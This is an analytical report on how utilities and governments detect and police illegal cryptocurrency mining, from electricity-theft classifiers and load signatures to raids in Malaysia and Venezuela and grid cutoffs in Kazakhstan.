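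The balance locates the loss to within one transformer but does not identify the customer responsible. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, combine two ways of narrowing the search. They measure how closely each customer's recorded consumption tracks the area's non-technical loss over time. A customer whose meter records only half the true consumption has a normal-looking load curve, but the missing half rises and falls with the recorded half. They also group thousands of load curves by shape and pick out the unusual ones. They report good results on Irish smart-meter data.

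A mine that bypasses the meter completely would be hard for both techniques to detect. Its load hardly varies, so the first technique has little to correlate, and the customer's metered household use may look ordinary. Inspectors would then have to check the lines and buildings in person.

### Overloads and an internet blackout

Where utilities lack transformer meters, the first sign of hidden mining is often strained equipment. *Investigating the Cryptocurrency Mining Loads' High Penetration Impact on Electric Power Grid* (Hajiaghapour-Moghimi, Heydari Tafreshi et al., 2024) estimates that if 5% of Tehran's households installed mining machines, residential customers' average peak demand would rise by about 27%. Engineers size local transformers on the assumption that households don't all use their appliances at once, which doesn't hold for mining machines that run constantly.

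ForkLog's *Illegal Mining Farm Overloads Power Grid in Makhachkala* reports that engineers in Dagestan's capital noticed an overloaded line and traced the overload to a private mine. Losses on the network there had reached about 70%. Engineers can use an overload to decide where to inspect, although it can have many innocent causes, such as cold weather or a failing transformer.

In 2025, Dagestan's grid company also tried the more drastic test of having internet and mobile providers briefly cut connections in Balakhani and Maidanskoye, two villages with frequent outages and an overloaded substation. Caucasian Knot's *Untsukul Hospital staff have achieved normalization of electricity supply* reports that the load immediately fell by 3.2 megawatts, which the company's then head, Arsen Gadzhiev, equated to about 900 mining machines. The two villages had 849 household accounts.

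The test relies on mining machines having no work to do without a connection to their pool. Other devices can't explain much of the drop. Even if every household had stopped using 100 watts of other equipment, that would be only 85 kilowatts, less than 3% of the total. The result is therefore good evidence of large-scale mining in the area, although it does not show which buildings held the machines. The test also cut off internet and phone service for everyone in both villages, so a utility could hardly repeat it across a city.

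### Load shape

When a mine's electricity does pass through a meter, its most distinctive feature is how little the load changes. Engineers describe this with the load factor:

load factor = average load / peak load

A house that averages 1 kilowatt and peaks at 6 has a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of 0.17, compared with 0.96 for a mine that averages 50 kilowatts and peaks at 52. Few businesses come close to the mine's figure, because most of their machinery stops when people go home at night.

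Some other businesses also use electricity around the clock. A cold store runs all year, but its compressors switch on and off and work harder in hot weather, so a utility can usually distinguish it from a mine with readings taken every 15 minutes. A telecom site has a flatter load but typically draws only a few kilowatts, like a very small mine. Ordinary data centres are the hardest to distinguish from mines because they also run many computers day and night. Their demand may vary more with their customers' activity, but a busy one can look just like a mine. The utility then has to find out who the customer is and what the contract says.

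The patent *Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium* describes a system that marks customers whose average daily consumption exceeds a set level over several days while fluctuating less than a set amount. The system then compares how much electricity the power plant associated with the customer generates with how much it delivers to the grid. A large difference suggests that the plant is selling power privately. This second check could help find the direct-supply mines that China's grid company could not see in 2021, provided that the plants report their generation honestly.

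Miners can make their load less flat by switching machines off, but idle machines earn nothing. A mine that shuts down for eight hours a day to resemble a factory loses a third of its output. Miners lose less money this way where electricity is expensive at certain hours, since they might have stopped then anyway. Flat load is therefore a better way to find mines that use stolen or heavily subsidised power than mines that respond to market prices.

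### Customer class and tariff

A simpler check compares a customer's consumption with their type of contract. Tavarov, a researcher at South Ural State University quoted in www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025), says some miners sign up as ordinary households and then connect up to 200 kilowatts of equipment. Gadzhiev equated 3.2 megawatts with the needs of 1,500 homes, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a customer drawing 200 kilowatts would use the same amount of power as about 94 homes, which a utility could notice without advanced statistics.

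Shakoor considers the typical home miner, with one machine on an existing meter, easy to catch by comparing consumption with the same period a year earlier. Farms and factories are harder to catch because some owners shut down unprofitable production lines and use their electricity allowance for mining, so total consumption barely changes. Subsidised tariffs make this attractive.

Software can also list the addresses where anomalies occur. ForkLog reports that the Russian telecoms company MTS has patented a system that analyses consumption in real time and maps suspected violators for inspection teams. The head of Rosseti, Russia's main grid company, told DL News that its own software looks for abnormal consumption and meter tampering in data from all types of meters.

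### Electrical noise, heat, traffic and tips

Mining machines also distort the current, because their power supplies draw it in pulses. This creates harmonics, which are components at multiples of the grid's frequency. In a three-phase supply, some of these add up in the neutral wire instead of cancelling out. Dindar and Gül carried out field tests on the neutral line and proposed using these patterns to locate mines (*The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms*, 2021). Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues found that a sample machine exceeded the permitted limits for the third harmonic.

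Other electronics also produce harmonics, and signals from different customers mix on shared lines. Shakoor notes that the method requires measuring equipment at each customer and often produces false alarms. It is better suited to checking a few suspects than to screening a city.

Heat cameras and microphones have a similar role. Nearly all the electricity a mine uses becomes heat, which fans or other cooling equipment must remove. But a bakery or a server room also gives off heat, and Shakoor reports that newer, quieter mining systems with good ventilation often defeat this method.

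Internet traffic can expose even a mine that pays for its power, because its machines must communicate with a mining pool. But the amount of data makes the search difficult. Shakoor describes a Czech study that cut 3.6 billion traffic records, covering nearly 100 terabytes, to 16 million, or 0.4%, for analysis. Investigators also need help from internet providers, and miners can route their traffic through intermediaries, as many Chinese miners probably did in 2021.

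Tips from residents can help authorities find mines without any equipment. Dagestan's authorities have asked residents to report loud machinery, overheated rooms and unusually high electricity use, and Iran has offered rewards for information. Neighbors may notice a mine before a utility does, but they can also mistake an ordinary cooling system for a mine or report someone they dislike.

| Signal | What else can cause it | Main use |
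|---|---|---|
| Gap in the transformer balance | Other theft, faulty meters, unrecorded connections | Starts an investigation |
| Overloaded line | Cold weather, failing equipment | Starts an investigation |
| High, flat load | Data centres, telecom sites, pumps | Starts an investigation |
| Consumption too high for the contract | Electric heating, an undeclared workshop | Starts an investigation |
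| Tip from the public | Ordinary cooling equipment, personal disputes | Starts an investigation |
| Drop in load during an internet cut | Other connected devices | Estimates mining in an area |
| Harmonics | Computers, LED lighting, chargers | Supports an existing suspicion |
| Heat or noise | Bakeries, server rooms, ventilation | Supports an existing suspicion |
| Traffic to a mining pool | Malware mining on a hacked computer | Supports an existing suspicion |

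### How well classifiers work

Researchers have tried to combine these signals in classifiers, programs that sort customers into likely miners and others. The two measures that matter most to a utility are precision, the share of flagged customers who are miners, and recall, the share of all miners the program flags. Researchers and developers most often advertise accuracy, the share of all customers the program labels correctly, but it can be misleading.

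The most direct test, *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025), used real meter data from 58 customers in Markazi province, Iran, 41 with illegal miners and 17 without. The meters recorded power and power factor every 15 minutes. Power factor measures how efficiently a customer's equipment draws current, and Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues measured about 0.99 for a mining machine, close to the maximum of 1. Simorgh and colleagues added features from dynamic mode decomposition, which breaks a series of readings into simpler patterns of growth, decay and oscillation.

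The study's best classifier trained on labelled examples was 85% accurate. The best one without labels, which divided customers into two groups, reached 74%, up from 62% using the meter readings alone. Since 41 of the 58 customers were miners, a program that called everyone a miner would have been 71% accurate. The 74% result is only two correct answers better, 43 instead of 41. The 85% result is a real improvement, but with so few customers its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%. The study shows precision and recall in charts without giving the figures.

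*Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining* (Amiri and Askari, 2022), an earlier study using data from the same utility, attributes part of the difficulty to Iranian power companies' finding that many normal customers used electricity much like those with miners. Shakoor gives water pumps and electric heaters as common sources of confusion. Amiri and Askari looked for combinations of readings that occurred often in one group but not the other, then used them to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that inspectors can follow. The tree was more accurate than the utility's existing systems.

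Research on electricity theft in general has far more data. *Towards Secure and Scalable Energy Theft Detection* (2026) uses records that State Grid released on 42,372 Chinese customers over 1,035 days, of whom 3,615 were thieves. It trains a shared model across several devices so that customers' raw readings need not go to a central computer. *EnThM* (2026) uses a simpler method, comparing new smart-meter readings with a running average and allowing for daily and seasonal changes. It reports high accuracy on benchmark data.

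These results don't transfer directly to mining. The State Grid records end in October 2016 and cover all kinds of electricity thieves, most of whom probably never mined. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, for the opposite reason to the Iranian study. Only 8.5% of the customers were thieves, so a program that labelled every customer honest would be 91.5% accurate without detecting any theft.

### Why accurate tests produce false leads

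Tavarov's team reports 98% accuracy for its method of finding miners. Suppose that it correctly identifies 98% of miners and 98% of other customers, and that a utility applies it to 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are miners. The program flags 98 of the miners. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 others, or 1,998 innocent customers. Precision is therefore

98 / (98 + 1,998) = 4.7%

Inspectors would have to visit about 21 addresses to find one mine. The result depends heavily on how common mines are:

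| Share of customers who are targets | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | Miners in the Markazi sample | 99% |
| 8.5% | Thieves in the State Grid data | 82% |
| 1% | One miner in 100 customers | 33% |
| 0.1% | One miner in 1,000 customers | 4.7% |

With 85% instead of 98%, the utility would flag 85 miners and 14,985 other customers, so only one in 177 flagged customers would be a miner. Simorgh and colleagues rate an algorithm higher if it misses fewer miners, but a utility with only a few inspection teams may care more about avoiding useless visits.

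Utilities can raise precision by first excluding customers who use too little power to run a sizable mine. Suppose that this leaves 2,000 of the 100,000 customers, including 80 of the 100 miners. Large users resemble mines more closely, so assume that the program now wrongly flags 10% of the non-miners. It would find 78 miners and flag 192 other customers, raising precision to 29%, but it would never consider the 20 smallest mines. A further check would help only if it makes different mistakes. Measuring heat, for example, would do little to clear a data centre flagged for its flat load, because data centres also give off a lot of heat.

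False leads matter less where mining is common. The two Dagestani villages had roughly one mining machine per household electricity account, so even a crude test would have found many real mines. The difficulty there was getting inspectors into the buildings and keeping the machines switched off.

### What electricity data miss

All these methods depend on the utility wanting to find mines and keeping honest records. Prosecutors alleged that the party chief in Fuzhou had the records altered. In Dagestan's Untsukul district, the local network lost 80% of its electricity, and the head of the republic, Sergei Melikov, ordered checks on current and former staff. He said residents had paid for their electricity, but the money for 80% of it had never reached the grid company. With losses that large, a transformer balance cannot distinguish a mine from theft, corruption or bad bookkeeping.

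Mines with their own generators never appear in a utility's data. Officials could look for them in fuel delivery records or a power plant's accounts, but would need to know which plants or generators to examine.

Small and short-lived sites are also hard to find. One machine draws only about as much power as a couple of electric heaters. Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes 71 machines in four rented premises in Johor, Malaysia, that had run for about a month before police raided them. At 3.5 kilowatts per machine, the sites would have drawn an average of about 62 kilowatts each, which is easy to see in hourly data but might appear on only one monthly bill. Rosseti's head told DL News that some Russian miners now work from trailers or shipping containers and can move at short notice. AI computing sites also become harder to find as they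 get smaller, because there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

A mine that pays for all its electricity leaves no gap in the energy balance. If it also has a commercial contract of the right size, its consumption fits its tariff, and its flat load looks like a data centre's. China obtained written pledges from data-centre operators that address this case, but they rely on the operators to tell the truth. To verify a pledge, officials have to examine the site's internet traffic or go inside and see what the computers are doing.

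## Raids against stolen power: Malaysia and Venezuela

Once a utility suspects that a building hides a mine, officials have to enter it and seize the machines. Police and electricity inspectors in Malaysia do this almost twice a day, and ministers have reported the totals to parliament. They have seized tens of thousands of machines since 2022, but electricity theft has not clearly fallen. Venezuela adopted a stricter rule, ordering every mine off its grid, but police seized thousands of machines in a single city two years later.

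### Theft is the offence

Mining is legal in Malaysia. Deputy energy minister Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir told parliament in November 2025 that no specific law regulates it (Malay Mail, 2025). His ministry relies on Section 37(3) of the Electricity Supply Act, which makes it a crime to use electricity dishonestly. Firms that mine openly must still register and pass energy-efficiency audits, according to The Standard's *Illegal crypto mining drained 1 bn of Malaysian power ministry*. Police are unlikely to pursue miners who do so and pay for their power.

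At business premises, the offence carries a fine of RM20,000 to RM1 million (about $4,800 to $240,000), up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum rises to RM5 million and ten years for a repeat offence. Penalties seem to be much lower for houses. When inspectors found two suspected mines in houses in May 2026, New Straits Times' *Illegal Bitcoin miners steal RM700m in power annually* (2026) gave the maximum as a RM50,000 fine and a year in prison. If that maximum applies to houses generally, the lower penalties give miners a reason to rent them, in addition to small loads being harder to spot.

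### From a suspicious meter to a courtroom

Many cases begin with a report from Tenaga Nasional, Malaysia's national utility. In February 2022 it told police about odd meter readings at two shophouses in the town of Banting, and the police seized 135 machines, according to The Star's *Kuala Langat cops seize 135 crypto-mining rigs over electricity theft suspicions* (2022). Others begin with complaints from neighbors. After repeated outages around Kajang, near Kuala Lumpur, the Energy Commission, which regulates electricity supply, monitored the area with Tenaga. In a joint raid in October 2022, they found 349 machines in five vacant buildings, according to the Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million* (2022).

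Raids usually involve several agencies. Tenaga's technicians trace the illegal connection, while police or the Commission secure the site and seize the equipment. Officials obtained court warrants before raids in July 2025, according to The Vibes' *Bitcoin power theft costs Malaysia RM4.8 billion says deputy minister* (2025). Police can add charges of theft or property damage under the Penal Code.

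Finding someone to charge is harder. The Vibes' *Cops bust illegal crypto mining centres in Batu Pahat* (2022) reported that when police broke into locked buildings there in September 2022, they found 204 machines and nobody inside. This must be common, because mines need so little attention. The name on the lease or the electricity account may not identify the operator either. Tenaga has found 85 cases of misused identity, and it does not pursue the victims. In July 2026, police in Johor arrested three men, a manager and two technicians. They earned about RM5,000 each and worked in buildings that the group had rented through a third party, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

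Those who do reach court may receive light penalties. A miner in Ipoh who had bypassed the meter pleaded guilty in October 2022 and paid RM20,000, the legal minimum, according to the Energy Commission's *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00* (2022). A trader in Sabah, on Borneo, received the same minimum in 2026 for bypassing a meter at business premises, according to the Daily Express's *Trader fined RM25,000 for electricity theft, illegal wiring* (2026). Nothing suggests that he was mining. Other cases are settled without a trial. Prosecutors then order the machines disposed of, and police have sometimes crushed them with a steamroller in front of the press.

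### What ministers told parliament

The figures most often quoted about Malaysia come from two ministries and cover different periods.

| Period | Figures | Source in parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to August 2025 | 13,827 premises, RM4.57 billion lost ($1.11 billion) | Energy ministry, written reply of 18 November 2025 |
| 2020 to 2025 | 14,489 premises, RM5.14 billion lost, 77 investigation papers | Energy minister Fadillah Yusof, 27 November 2025 |
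| 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 raids, 75,578 machines, 629 arrests | Deputy home minister Shamsul Anuar Nasarah, July 2026 |

The dollar figure comes from The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025). Fadillah's higher total, from The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025), covers electricity theft "mostly" linked to mining, so it may include some theft unrelated to mining. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) confirms the arrests and the approximate number of machines. The number of raids and the exact machine count come from ChinaTechNews's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), which also reports that the deputy minister was answering a question about why there were so few prosecutions.

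His numbers work out as follows:

- 75,578 machines / 3,049 raids = about 25 machines per raid
- 629 arrests / 3,049 raids = about one arrest for every five raids
- 75,578 machines / 629 arrests = about 120 machines per arrest

Dzafri (2022) reports in *This is how a sting operation shut down a bitcoin mining syndicate* that Malaysian authorities arrested 528 people in 2021. The average since then has been 142 a year. The difference may be because miners have learned to stay away from their machines, or because the two counts use different definitions.

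Fadillah's 77 investigation papers cannot be all the cases, because Dzafri gives 570 cases for 2021 alone. The 77 may include only the Energy Commission's papers. In an undated statement, the commission mentions 46 of its own papers that had ended in court or in a settlement.

Many of the sites Tenaga finds probably never lead to a raid. It found about 200 sites a month between 2020 and August 2025, while the authorities have made about 58 raids a month since 2022. One raid can cover several buildings, and Tenaga can also simply disconnect a site, as it did at an unoccupied house in Melaka in February 2026.

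### What a miner stands to lose

The deputy minister's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a miner's machine was to be seized. In The Star's *Cops halt bitcoin syndicate's power theft* (2025), police in the state of Terengganu say that 45 machines were taking RM36,000 of electricity a month, or RM800 each. At that rate, miners would need about 73,000 machines to steal RM700 million of power a year, the figure in the New Straits Times headline. Fadillah's total, averaged over six years, implies about 89,000 machines. The raids removed about 17,100 machines a year, so a machine's chance of seizure was roughly 19% to 23% a year.

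That could be too low, because some loss estimates look inflated. Police in the northern state of Perlis seized 259 machines on 31 December 2025 and put Tenaga's losses there at RM15.55 million, according to Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026). At RM800 a month each, the machines would have taken more than six years to use that much electricity. If Tenaga overstates its losses, fewer machines are running than its figures imply, and each one is more likely to be seized.

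A miner who steals power can expect to make, per machine and month,

profit = R − s × V − a × F − C

where R is the revenue, s the chance that police seize the machine that month, V the price of a replacement, a the number of arrests per machine per month, F the fine and C other costs such as wages and rent. The table uses RM5,000 for a replacement, which is how police valued the Terengganu machines, and assumes that every arrest ends in a fine.

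| Item | RM per machine per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue (average machine of mid-2024, at mid-November 2026 prices) | 430 |
| Expected loss from seizure | 90 |
| Expected fine, at the minimum of RM20,000 | 3 |
| Expected fine, at the maximum of RM1 million | 160 |
| Wages, as in the Johor case | 210 |
| Electricity, for a miner who pays | 800 |

A miner paying for electricity would lose RM370 a month on such a machine before any other cost. A miner who steals power and pays the minimum fines has about RM130 a month left for rent and wear. Theft therefore keeps machines in use that honest miners would have to scrap or sell. These machines are also the cheapest to replace, and the ones from Batu Pahat were worth about RM1,000 each.

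The margin is thin because bitcoin's price was low in late 2026. At the record price of October 2025, the same machine would have earned about twice as much, and the extra income would have been several times the expected cost of seizure and fines combined. The Johor police estimated that 71 machines had mined coins worth RM80,000 to RM100,000 in about a month, or at least RM1,130 each. Their estimate is probably too high, since even a new machine would have earned only about RM790 at November's rates.

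Fining everyone arrested the maximum would eliminate the profit in the table, but not the profit of a mine with newer machines or no staff. Catching more people would have a similar effect, because only people who are caught can be fined. The calculation leaves out prison, which may deter managers and technicians more than any fine, but probably deters owners less if the police rarely find them.

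Akmal said in July 2025 that more people were willing to take the risk. Cases in Melaka rose from 30 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, and Tenaga's losses there nearly tripled to RM29.63 million, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining: TNB Lost Nearly RM30 Million In Electricity Theft In Melaka* (2026). Better detection could explain some of the increase.

### Why the raids never finish

Police keep finding bitcoin mines in the same places. In the Hilir Perak district, they seized 305 machines in three raids in February 2022, according to The Star's *Bitcoin mining rigs worth RM610,000 seized in Hilir Perak* (2022). Bernama's *Police Seize 41 Bitcoin Machines In Teluk Intan* (2026) reported that they took another 41 in the district's main town in January 2026, without arresting anyone. Six months later they seized 75 more there, according to Awani's *Polis rampas 75 mesin lombong bitcoin haram di Teluk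 Intan* (2026).

Nearby Seri Iskandar also had repeated raids that year. The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) covers raids there in July, and Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar* reports the seizure of another 48 machines in November. The raids evidently did not deter miners from operating in either town, though these reports don't show that the same people came back.

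Police can seize the machines and cut the illegal connection in a raid, but the owner can still rent another building. Miners move between abandoned sites and use heat shields and cameras to avoid detection, according to VnExpress' *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity*. One mine found in 2022 in a disused shopping mall kept running until early 2025, when a viral TikTok video led to its closure. Somebody already knew where the mine was, so the authorities apparently lacked the will or the staff to act.

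Raids still reduce the amount of mining. A machine that would otherwise run for three years lasts about two years and three months on average if it faces a one-in-five chance of seizure each year. If miners keep buying machines at the same rate, raids leave about a quarter fewer running. The reduction would be larger if raids also deterred some miners. But Tenaga found 2,397 cases in 2024, close to its average since 2020, which suggests that new mines have replaced the ones it closed.

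In November 2025, a Malaysian committee of ministries, police and regulators debated a national ban on mining. The Star's *Energy ministry to set up committee to curb electricity theft* (2025) describes a stronger Electricity Supply Act as the other option. Under a ban, prosecutors would no longer have to prove theft, and mines that pay for their power would become illegal too. A ban would do little to help police find the mines that steal power, which are already illegal.

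### Venezuela's licences and its cutoff

Venezuela's cryptocurrency regulator, Sunacrip, began by legalising mining for licensed operators in September 2020 and telling them to join a state-run mining pool. This should have given the government a list of mines, like the list Sichuan used in 2021.

The regulator, Sunacrip, then collapsed in a corruption scandal. In March 2023 police arrested its head, Joselit Ramírez, during an investigation into missing revenue from the state oil company, which had sold some of its oil for cryptocurrency. The oil minister, Tareck El Aissami, resigned, and the government appointed a board to run and reorganise Sunacrip. Many licensed miners lost their business because their mines shut down during the investigation.

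In May 2024 Venezuela's electricity ministry announced that it would disconnect all cryptocurrency mines from the national grid, to protect a system with frequent blackouts. Police had just seized about 2,000 machines in Maracay, an industrial city west of Caracas.

Two years later, on 18 May 2026, the authorities seized about 4,000 more in the city's San Vicente industrial zone, according to *Venezuela Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Operations* (Miller, 2026). The government had restated its ban 11 days earlier. In the latest known case, police caught a man in Maracay with only seven machines, according to *Decomisadas 7 máquinas de minar criptomonedas* (Diaz, 2026).

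The May raid seized about as many machines as 160 average raids in Malaysia. At 3.5 kilowatts each, they would have drawn 14 megawatts, which a working utility could hardly overlook on an industrial estate. Venezuela's grid company has much less information than Tenaga for detecting such a load. Many of its customers have no working meter and supply often fails, so a large gap in the accounts or an overloaded line is not unusual. Someone may also have protected the mine, though Miller offers no evidence of that.

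### Raids compared with a cutoff

If each machine used 3.5 kilowatts, all the equipment Malaysia seized in 53 months would have drawn about 265 megawatts. In June 2021, a single order closing the mines in Xinjiang's Zhundong zone reportedly shut down seven times that load on the day it was issued.

Malaysia could not have copied the Zhundong order, which applied to large mines whose locations officials knew. Malaysian thieves have no supply contract to cancel, and their power comes through the same lines as their neighbors', so Tenaga would have to black out a whole street to stop a mine it had not yet located. Venezuela did order a national cutoff, but such an order stops only the mines that the grid company can identify and is willing to disconnect.

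China has needed both methods: cutoffs for its large, known mines, and site-by-site inspections like Malaysia's for the hidden ones.

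## Switching off licensed miners first: Kazakhstan and Iran

Kazakhstan disconnected its registered miners in January 2022, and Iran has ordered similar shutdowns since 2021. A grid that runs short of power on a winter evening has to shed load within hours. Raids are too slow for that, so a government can cut off only the mines it has on record in time. In both countries, the miners who had followed the rules therefore lost power first, while unregistered mines could keep running until inspectors found them.

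### Kazakhstan runs short

By 30 September 2021, Kazakhstan's electricity consumption was 7% higher than a year earlier, after growing by about 2% in each of the two previous years. The Government of Kazakhstan (2021) attributed the 7% increase to mining centres. KEGOC, the state-run national grid operator, confirmed that the country was short of power. Miners arriving from China contributed to the shortage, but KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) also mentions frequent faults at power plants.

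KEGOC began rationing miners' electricity that September. In October the energy ministry drafted an order limiting each new mine to 1 megawatt for two years. Cryptonewz's *Kazakhstan to Limit Power for Crypto Mining to 100 MW Nationwide* (2021) reports that the order would also cap the whole industry at 100 megawatts, but Tully's *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery* (2022) describes that cap as applying to new mines. Tully's version is more plausible, because registered mines already used several times that much. The shortage continued, and in a parliamentary inquiry of 24 November 2021, deputies complained that rolling blackouts had reached households that month and that the country was importing expensive electricity from Russia.

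The energy minister nevertheless promised on 10 November not to disconnect legal miners as long as they did not endanger the country's energy security, according to Cryptonewz's *Kazakhstan Won’t Restrict Electricity to Lawful Crypto Miners, Minister Says* (2021). The same month, Kursiv's *Kazakhstan Lifts Restrictions on Legal Miners* (2021) reported an end to rationing for these miners. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also said that legal miners could continue operating without additional restrictions, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*.

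### The mines KEGOC could not see

Kazakh officials call registered miners "white" and the others "grey". Different officials estimated how much power each group used, within a few months of each other.

| Group | Estimated load | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Registered mines | Over 600 MW | Energy minister, early January 2022 |
| Registered mines | About 700 MW | Deputy prime minister, late January 2022 |
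| Unregistered mines already identified | 340 MW | Energy minister, early January 2022 |
| All unregistered mines | Over 1,000 MW | Digital development minister, early 2022 |

The energy minister's figures come from The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* (2022). The last estimate comes from CryptoPotato's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down 106 Crypto Mining Farms*, a weaker source, but it fits the hashrate data. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021, which would have drawn 1.74 gigawatts at that year's average efficiency. Registered mines using 700 megawatts and unregistered mines using 1,000 add up to 1.7 gigawatts, almost the same amount. If these figures are right, the government had only about 40% of the country's mining on record.

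Deputy Prime Minister Roman Sklyar explained in a letter published by the Parliament of Kazakhstan (2022) why the grid operator, KEGOC, could not identify unregistered miners. They bought their electricity through local supply companies, whose customers did not need a permit from KEGOC. KEGOC could see that a supply company was using more power but not which customer was responsible.

On 18 November 2021, energy inspectors found one such mine, housed in containers, near one of KEGOC's main high-voltage substations. The containers stood on the premises of a transformer maintenance firm that had declared a capacity of 0.3 megawatts, according to KEGOC. They belonged to another company, which took its power through the firm's connection. People also mined at home. A student told Estecahandy about a party in a three-bedroom flat in Almaty, the largest city, where running machines filled two of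 the bedrooms.

### The January cutoff

On 21 January 2022, KEGOC told miners that their planned electricity supply was "completely canceled" from 24 January until midnight on 31 January, according to a memo quoted in CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). A KEGOC spokeswoman confirmed the dates in Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*. Some miners may have lost power earlier, as Alan Dorjiyev, head of the industry association, told Neftegaz.RU that KEGOC had stopped supplying them on 17 January.

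If every registered mine shut down, a single memo cut electricity demand by about 700 megawatts, more than twice the load of all the machines Malaysian police seized in 53 months.

On the second day of the cutoff, a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. Critics blamed miners, but KEGOC blamed a short circuit in Uzbekistan that shut down six units at a power plant, removing more than 1,500 megawatts of supply. KEGOC said Uzbekistan then drew the missing power from Kazakhstan, which overloaded the line that supplies the Kazakh south. Unregistered mines may have reduced the grid's spare capacity, but registered ones could hardly have contributed because KEGOC had already disconnected them.

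Miners' power supply did not fully return to normal at the end of January. By late February, KEGOC had imposed "380 MW electric power limits" on miners, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The phrase could mean that miners were allowed to use up to 380 megawatts or that KEGOC had cut their supply by 380 megawatts. With about 700 megawatts registered, roughly half of the lawful industry was without power under either reading.

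### The search for unregistered mines

Finding the other mines took officials much more work. Teams from the energy ministry and the police had to travel to each site.

| Date (2022) | Action | Load removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 28 January | Disconnection of unregistered mines after inspections | 120 MW |
| 24–31 January | Cutoff of registered mines | About 700 MW |
| 18–20 February | Raids on unregistered mines in four regions | 202 MW |
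| By 15 March | Closure of 106 mines | No reliable figure |

The government counted 34 sites in the February raids. Estecahandy cites an energy ministry count of 13 farms for the same 202 megawatts, perhaps because some farms had several sites. The average site was large by either count, at 6 or 16 megawatts. Together, the inspections and the February raids removed 322 megawatts, less than a third of the estimated unregistered load.

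The March figures come from the country's financial monitoring agency. Owners closed 55 of the mines voluntarily and the authorities closed the other 51 by force, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022). Sharma (2022) adds that the agency opened 25 criminal cases and seized more than 67,000 pieces of equipment. If these were all mining machines of average power, they would have drawn about 235 megawatts. But according to Estecahandy, the agency said its campaign had reduced national consumption by 600 megawatt-hours a day, which is a constant load of only 25 megawatts. The agency may have confused megawatts with megawatt-hours, although a reduction of 600 megawatts would be surprisingly large.

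Many of these mines had help from people who controlled electricity. Investigators found one near the southern city of Taraz, in a former textile factory that was buying power at a preferential rate, officially to make clothes. Its backers had allegedly bribed staff at the regional grid company and the local supplier with up to 1.5 million tenge, about $3,000. Two greenhouse businesses had sold their surplus electricity to miners.

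The agency also named prominent owners, including Bolat Nazarbayev, brother of the former president Nursultan Nazarbayev, and Alexander Klebanov, whose group owned power plants and distribution networks in the north. A miner told Estecahandy that employees of Klebanov's companies had connected buildings to the grid without being told that the buildings were mines. Both men gave up mining at the state's request, and neither faced prosecution for it.

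Estecahandy connects the publicity to Tokayev's wider effort to strip the Nazarbayev circle of its assets after the unrest of January 2022. The campaign may therefore have succeeded partly because of a political conflict. Officials who had been unable or unwilling to close these mines in 2021 could do so once the owners had lost their protection.

### An accidental test: cutting the internet

Three weeks before the power cutoff, the government had unintentionally stopped much of the country's mining when it shut down the internet in response to spreading protests over fuel prices. Cloudflare's *Internet shut down in Kazakhstan amid unrest* (2022) dates the full shutdown to shortly after 10:30 UTC on 5 January, based on the company's own traffic data. Over the next two days, the connection returned three times, for about three hours each, around the time of the president's announcements.

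As in the Dagestan villages, machines could not mine without a connection to their pool, so the shutdown tested how much mining a state could stop by cutting network access alone.

About 12% of the world's hashrate disappeared within a few hours, according to data from The Block that Tully cites. The largest pools lost 11% between 5 and 6 January, according to CoinDesk's *Major Mining Pools’ Bitcoin Hashrate Nears Recovery* (2022). bne IntelliNews' *Internet blackouts amid Kazakhstan crisis ‘knock 13.4% off Bitcoin hashrate’* (2022) reports a fall from about 205 to 177.33 EH/s. That estimate is probably too high, since a drop of almost 28 EH/s is more than Cambridge ever recorded for all of Kazakhstan.

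Kazakhstan had 18.1% of world hashrate in August and 13.22% in January, so a global loss of 11% to 12% would mean the shutdown stopped between 60% and 90% of Kazakh mining. The upper end is less likely because the January share already includes the effects of the shutdown.

Some mines probably had other connections. Canaan, which had more than 10,000 machines in the country, told Forkast that its operations there remained normal. Samson Mow of Blockstream, a company that broadcasts Bitcoin data by satellite, said many other miners had no backup.

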